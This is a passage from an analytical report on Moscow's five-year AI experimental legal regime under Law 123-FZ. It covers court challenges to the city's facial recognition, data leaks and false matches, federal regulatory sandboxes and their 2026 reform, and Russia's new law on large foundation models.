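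Before July 2020, the city did not rely on a special law for facial recognition. Human Rights Watch's *Moscow’s Use of Facial Recognition Technology Challenged* explains that Russian law required explicit consent for collecting biometric data through facial recognition, but made exceptions in vague laws on public security and crime. The Department argued that the rules on biometric data did not apply at all, because its recordings contained images but no personal data. It did not know the names of people on the police lists and left identification to the police.

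Moscow courts accepted this position. A November 2019 lawsuit challenged the suspected use of facial recognition in a protester's arrest. *Russia Expands Facial Recognition Despite Privacy Concerns* (Human Rights Watch, 2020) reports that the Savyolovsky district court rejected the suit, largely on the Department's reasoning, and ruled that such data was not personal.

The activist Alyona Popova and the politician Vladimir Milov brought a broader challenge after joining an authorised rally of at least 20,000 people in Moscow on 29 September 2019. Everyone there had to pass through metal detectors with cameras at eye level. Popova and Milov complained to a court in January 2020. According to their lawyer, Kirill Koroteyev of the human rights group Agora, a representative of the Department confirmed at a hearing that the city had used facial recognition at the rally. The court dismissed the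 complaint in March 2020, a month before Russia adopted Law 123-FZ. In July they applied to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that Russia had violated their privacy and freedom of assembly and discriminated against them for their political views.

The European Court ruled on facial recognition in Moscow in another case, *Glukhin v. Russia*, on 4 July 2023. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of his protest online and arrested him in the metro a week later. He said officers told him that facial recognition cameras had spotted him. A Russian court fined him for demonstrating without notice. The European Court found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression. The judgment came three years into the Moscow regime, but the protest and arrest took place eight months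 before Law 123-FZ.

### What Law 123-FZ added

The law might have helped participants train or improve facial recognition programs by giving them easier access to anonymised data. It also gave the city power over camera owners, which could have brought more private cameras into the city's system. The provision on faces in regional datasets came only in 2024.

Human Rights Watch (2021), in *Broad Facial Recognition Use Undermines Rights*, goes further, describing Law 123-FZ as allowing the city to test facial recognition "free of most of the personal data legislation restrictions". This overstates the change. The law's exceptions covered anonymised data, but a face is compared with a wanted list to identify someone. Russia's general rules on biometric data still applied to that use, unless one accepted the Department's argument that they had never applied to it.

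The available evidence suggests that the regime did not change facial recognition either. The city ran the system itself and defended it with arguments that did not depend on Law 123-FZ. A company that supplied the software may have been a participant in the regime, and the city may have used its power over private cameras, but no court decided a case on either basis.

### Leaks and mistaken identity

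The best-known leak came shortly after the regime began. In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a 20-year-old volunteer for the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, answered an advertisement on the messaging app Telegram, paid 16,000 roubles (about $200) and sent a photograph of herself. Two days later, according to Bacchi, she received 79 snapshots with times and addresses from the previous month, which clearly showed where she lived and worked and what her daily habits were. Human Rights Watch reports that 71% of the information was correct. She sued the Department on 16 September 2020.

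That year Roskomsvoboda documented at least seven cases, including hers, in which residents' data was for sale. The group's lawyers pointed out that she had bought a month of her own movements, although city policy allowed storage for only two to five days. The group also found that police received facial recognition data through easily shared online links. The Department told Bacchi that reports of illegal access were rare, that it passed them on for investigation, and that giving others access was a crime. The authorities put two police officers under investigation.

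The Department's reply addresses the illegal sale but not the weakness in its legal position. If the city's recordings contained no personal data, one photograph should not have been enough to buy a record of a particular woman's movements. Russia's personal data law covers information about an *identifiable* person, so it should not matter that the Department leaves identifying people to the police.

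Errors like those in Kuznetsova's file can also lead police to pursue the wrong person. Sergey Mezhuyev told Roskomsvoboda in October 2020 that police had detained, searched and fingerprinted him in the metro after a false match with a wanted man. He said the system had compared his face with a rough composite sketch. The next month, a security officer at a shopping centre stopped Anton Leushin, saying that facial recognition had identified him as a thief. Police questioned him for six hours before he proved his alibi. That system may have belonged to the shopping centre rather than the city.

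The leaks and false matches happened after 1 July 2020, but they exposed failures in police access, storage and matching. The exceptions in Law 123-FZ did not concern any of these.

### Whether the law emboldened the city

Koroteyev said in Human Rights Watch's report of September 2021 that the law had "made Moscow authorities feel like they can do whatever they want", so that they neglected the personal data law and disregarded international standards. This can be true even if the city never used the law's exceptions. Parliament had just told the city government to experiment with AI, and officials may well have taken that as approval of what they were already doing.

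The city's later conduct fits his claim. By September 2021 the network had grown to 125,000 cameras. On 27 August the city had invited bids for an upgrade that would let police follow people and their frequent companions. It also planned filters for age, gender and race, and a way to recognise people by their silhouette when their faces were hidden. After protests in January 2021 over the arrest of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, the media reported that the authorities had used facial recognition to detain and prosecute more than a dozen protesters and passers-by. The Department replied that the upgrade would make residents safer and protect data better, and that the metro system had detected 221 wanted people in July.

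Moscow was already using facial recognition in much the same way before the law. The city had used it at Popova and Milov's rally in 2019, and in February 2020 it announced plans to use the technology to catch people evading quarantine. A Moscow court had already found the city's use of it lawful. Facial recognition was also spreading where the law did not apply. In September 2020 the newspaper *Kommersant* reported plans for such cameras in ten other Russian cities, and a year later the regions outside Moscow had more than 5,000.

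The city also had little reason to fear a public backlash. In August 2020 the Levada Centre, an independent pollster, found that about half of Muscovites approved of facial recognition. Koroteyev knew the system well from his clients' case but gave no example of a decision the city made because of Law 123-FZ. The law may have added to officials' confidence, but favourable courts and weak oversight of the police explain most of what they did.

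## The federal sandboxes and what followed after July 2025

The Moscow regime could not lift the rule that every car needs a driver, so developers of driverless vehicles turned to the federal sandbox law, 258-FZ of 31 July 2020. The law covers eight fields: medicine, transport, farming, finance, distance selling, construction, public services and industry. The government can add others. Each experiment has its own programme, which lists the participants, the place and the rules they may disregard.

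| | Moscow regime | Federal sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Nobody had to propose an experiment; companies applied to join the register | A company, entrepreneur or public body proposes a particular experiment |
| Who approves | The city government | The federal government, or the central bank for finance |
| What participants may disregard | Some limits on using anonymised personal data | The rules listed in the programme |
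| Maximum length | Five years for the whole regime | Three years per experiment, with a possible one-year extension; five years under the 2026 reform |
| How officials assess results | The Coordination Council monitors the regime and sends proposals at the end | Participants report against set indicators, and officials decide whether to make the special rules permanent |

### How a federal sandbox works

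The proposer sends the Ministry of Economic Development a draft programme and an assessment of the risks to life, health and property. The ministry asks for opinions from the field's regulator, a business association and, if the experiment covers a single region, that region's government. If everyone agrees, the deadlines add up to 85 working days, or about four months. If they disagree, a coordinating body tries to settle the dispute and rejects the proposal if it cannot. The Moscow government wrote the rules of its own regime, but here it is only one of several bodies consulted.

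For example, a letter from the Ministry of Economic Development describes a regime proposed by Sber Automotive Technologies and other applicants for carrying passengers and goods in driverless vehicles in several regions. The ministry circulated the proposal with a draft government decree.

A programme can override a federal statute only if that statute expressly allows it. Parliament therefore had to amend other statutes before the sandboxes could do much, and it did so with Law 331-FZ of 2 July 2021. According to Neznamov and colleagues, this opened the way for driverless taxis, heavy cargo drones, telemedicine and the analysis of large health datasets. Some activities remain off limits, including any that put state secrets or critical information infrastructure at high risk.

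The federal sandbox law is also clearer than Law 123-FZ, which left questions about harm largely open. Whoever causes harm must pay compensation, even if the programme permitted the action. In July 2024 Law 169-FZ added compulsory liability insurance for participants. According to Neznamov and colleagues, it also provided for commissions to investigate harm and identify who was responsible.

The greatest difference is how an experiment ends. Participants in a federal sandbox must report at least 70 working days before the experiment expires. The ministry then has 30 working days to combine their reports, consult experts and hold a public discussion. The ministry, the regulator and the business association must say whether the special rules should become general law, with or without changes, or be dropped. The government can then start to change the law or extend the experiment by a year.

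Even this procedure has been slow to produce permanent rules. The first sandbox for driverless vehicles dates from March 2022. The legal news agency RAPSI reported in *Experts Discuss the Law on Driverless Transport* (30 October 2026) that the general law on driverless transport was still a bill.

### The driverless tram

Moscow's driverless tram shows how easy it is to confuse the two systems. *Driverless Tram*, a presentation by the tram's operator, the Moscow Metro, describes three stages. Tests in the city began in May 2024 without passengers, with a driver and a system that duplicated the driver's actions. Passengers then joined test trips. In September 2025 the tram began regular trips in the Strogino district without a driver. An employee still rides along but takes no part in driving it.

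The tram has six cameras, three radars and four lidars, which use lasers to measure distance. The cameras help it distinguish pedestrians, dogs and traffic lights, and the radars help in bad weather. The Metro planned to equip 15 trams by the end of 2026 and wants two-thirds of the city's trams to be driverless by 2030.

The Metro credits an "experimental legal regime for driverless transport" adopted in Moscow, without naming the law. It almost certainly means a federal sandbox, because the Moscow regime covered AI in general rather than transport specifically, and had expired two months before the driverless trips began. The Metro also calls Moscow the first Russian city to *initiate* such a regime. That fits the federal procedure, in which a public body may propose an experiment but the federal government approves it.

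This division of roles matters because the city is also the developer. The Metro's staff wrote all the software, and the Moscow government owns the technology. Under Law 123-FZ, the city would have written the special rules for its own tram.

### The end of the Moscow regime

The regime lapsed on 1 July 2025 unless parliament extended its term. There is no public sign that parliament did so or that officials announced the regime's closure. Neznamov and colleagues, who were still checking their sources in July 2025, describe the regime in the present tense but do not mention a new term.

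An official evaluation is equally hard to find, although the Coordination Council was due to send its proposals to the federal government at this point. The Association of European Businesses had forecast that the experiment would probably change existing norms. The Council may have reported in private, but companies and residents still cannot see what five years of special rules achieved or whether anyone's data was misused.

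Parts of Law 123-FZ outlasted the experiment. Most of its rules on regional datasets were scheduled to take effect on 1 September 2025, two months after the experiment ended, which would have made little sense if the whole law were to expire with it. Olifirenko also treats the article on faces and voices as a lasting part of the law. The exceptions that Law 123-FZ added to the personal data law remain useful because they have also applied to the federal sandboxes since 2021.

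The experiment itself most likely ended, and with it the register, the participants' access to data and the city's special rules. If so, a company that had trained a model on city data had to destroy its copy by July and wait at least two months before it could use a regional dataset. It would then have had to work inside the city's system, if that system was ready.

### The 2026 reform of the federal law

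Until 2026, a federal sandbox required a "legal barrier", meaning existing rules that made an innovation impossible or much harder to introduce. A driverless taxi company could cite the rule that every car needs a driver, but a company whose product no rule mentioned could not show such a barrier.

Such a company may want a sandbox even though nothing forbids its product, because a lack of rules can also stop a project. An airport may refuse to let driverless baggage vehicles near aircraft if nobody has decided who directs them or who pays for a collision. Factories may hesitate to share machine data if no rule governs what the recipient may do with it. A sandbox can supply temporary rules in such cases.

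According to RAPSI's *Experiments with Digital Innovations to Be Allowed Without a Legal Barrier* (2026), the bill's explanatory note similarly argues that because Russia had no special legislation on AI, developers could test it only in fields that already had rules, such as road traffic. For the same reason, planned sandboxes for driverless vehicles at airports and for the exchange of industrial data had failed to start. The trade news site Sostav reports in *State Duma Passes Law Simplifying the Launch of AI Experiments* (2026) that Maxim Topilin, chair of the State Duma's economic policy committee, said the reform would open both fields.

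The Duma passed the bill on 10 June 2026 and the Federation Council approved it a week later. The bill drops the requirement for a legal barrier and raises the maximum term from three years to five. Its drafters considered three years too short for most tests, and the government had already extended six of the seven programmes nearing expiry. Participants may also leave by submitting a request with reasons.

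Law 123-FZ had all three features in 2020. The reform brought the federal sandboxes closer to Moscow's design, but the reasons given for it were the federal sandboxes' own difficulties. For five years, the Moscow regime had been open to AI in fields without rules. Any useful tests there would have been an obvious argument for the bill, but RAPSI's account of the explanatory note includes none.

The same article gives figures for the federal sandboxes since 2021:

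| Field | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Drones | 11 |
| Driverless land transport | 4 |
| Medicine | 2 |
| State and municipal services | 2 |
| Total | 19 |

More than 225 participants had joined, including 201 companies, 23 individual entrepreneurs and two public bodies. Over 150,000 people had used their services. Fifteen of the 19 experiments concerned vehicles, roughly as one would expect from the old requirement, since aviation and road traffic have many rules that can act as barriers. One can infer little about medical AI in general from the small number of medical experiments, because Moscow's radiology experiment had analysed millions of scans on a separate legal basis.

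### Moscow's regimes in November 2026

*Artificial Intelligence in Moscow* (2026), an article in the parliamentary newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*, reports that Moscow had six experimental legal regimes by late November 2026, mostly for driverless transport. It also says that a regime for delivery robots was added in early October, but it is unclear whether the six include it.

The Russian government created a three-year federal regime for delivery robots in 34 regions, as the Moskva news agency reports in *Experimental Legal Regime for Delivery Robots Introduced in 34 Regions* (2026). A robot may weigh up to 120 kg without its load and must carry a QR code that identifies its operator. It may travel at up to 25 km/h on cycle paths and 10 km/h in pedestrian areas, according to *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*'s *A Third of Russia's Regions Get an Experimental Legal Regime for Rovers* (2026).

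Moscow's driverless cars also come under federal rules. Neznamov and colleagues list three government driverless-vehicle decrees from 2022. One lets Yandex, the Russian technology company, test cars at certain places in Moscow with a test driver in the driver's or front passenger seat. The legal basis of the city's remaining regimes is less certain, because the federal law also lets regions set up experiments within their own powers. But none of the regimes identified here relies on Law 123-FZ.

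The city also counts more than 130 completed AI projects, in construction, transport, medicine, education, culture and the environment. Alexei Shaposhnikov, the speaker of Moscow's city parliament, gave the figure in *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*'s *More Than 130 AI Projects Completed in Moscow* (2026). The total includes projects outside the sandbox, since most uses of AI need no exemption from the law. The newspaper's November article gives two examples: programs that help doctors interpret CT scans, and algorithms that analyse traffic while an employee decides whether to close a road. The CT programs are part of the radiology experiment, and the city began to automate its traffic system in 2011. Some of the other projects may have used data that a participant obtained under Law 123-FZ, but the total does not count these separately.

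Law 123-FZ influenced the rules for data in federal sandboxes. Since July 2021, sandbox participants have been able to use anonymised personal data without consent, under the exceptions that Law 123-FZ created in the personal data law. They may not pass the data on and must destroy it when they leave. These conditions closely resemble Moscow's, but Parliament adopted them only a year after the Moscow regime began, so it was probably reusing an existing legal solution rather than acting on the experiment's results.

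After a round table on AI in October 2026, Shaposhnikov proposed extending Moscow's experience with AI and sandboxes to the whole country. He said he would raise the matter in the Council of Legislators, an advisory body to the federal parliament whose commission on information policy he chairs. He wants federal law to protect people who use AI services, settle who is responsible for decisions made with AI, and provide a way to correct mistakes.

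This resembles the task that Law 123-FZ gave the Coordination Council, but it comes more than a year after the regime's term ended and through a different body. The sandboxes Shaposhnikov wants to extend are already partly national, as the delivery robots show. Moscow has more to offer other regions from its practical experience, especially in radiology, where it has years of results. The insurance and commissions in the federal sandboxes are a better starting point for handling liability than Law 123-FZ.

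### The law on large foundation models

Russia's first law devoted to AI models took effect on 1 September 2026. It covers large foundation models, defined as those that have at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and are general enough to support many tasks and other software. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, describe the law as a bargain between developers and the state. A model can gain "sovereign" or "national" status, which can bring state support and perhaps a protected market. In return, its developer must be a Russian company and generate and store answers in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The model must also conform to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", but the government has not yet decided how to test this.

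The law does not appear to draw on the Moscow experiment. Kuteynikov and Popovets trace its background to the national AI strategy and the federal sandboxes, and they give political reasons for its final form. A draft published in March 2026 covered individual rights and the duties of developers and users of AI. Lawyers, businesses and organisations close to the government criticised it heavily, and by June a narrower bill had replaced it. The requirement to keep answers in Russia resembles the Moscow regime's rule on storing data in the city, but the state had already spent decades extending its control over where data is kept.

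The March draft came closer to Law 123-FZ's fourth aim, a comprehensive system of rules for AI. The law that replaced it leaves out most of the AI that Moscow used during the experiment. Programs that look for tumours or match faces are usually too specialised to count as foundation models, no matter how much harm their mistakes can do. The Gaidar Institute, a Moscow economic research centre, notes in *New Laws in Russia* (2026) that smaller but potentially high-risk systems remain outside the new rules.

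In September 2026 the Kremlin published President Putin's instruction to consider another AI sandbox limited to one place, this time in Sirius, a federal territory on the Black Sea. The experimental regime would cover Russian foundation models and the electronics they need. The prime minister and the head of Sirius's council must report by 1 May 2027, according to *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*'s *Sirius May Launch an Experiment to Develop Russian AI Technologies* (2026).
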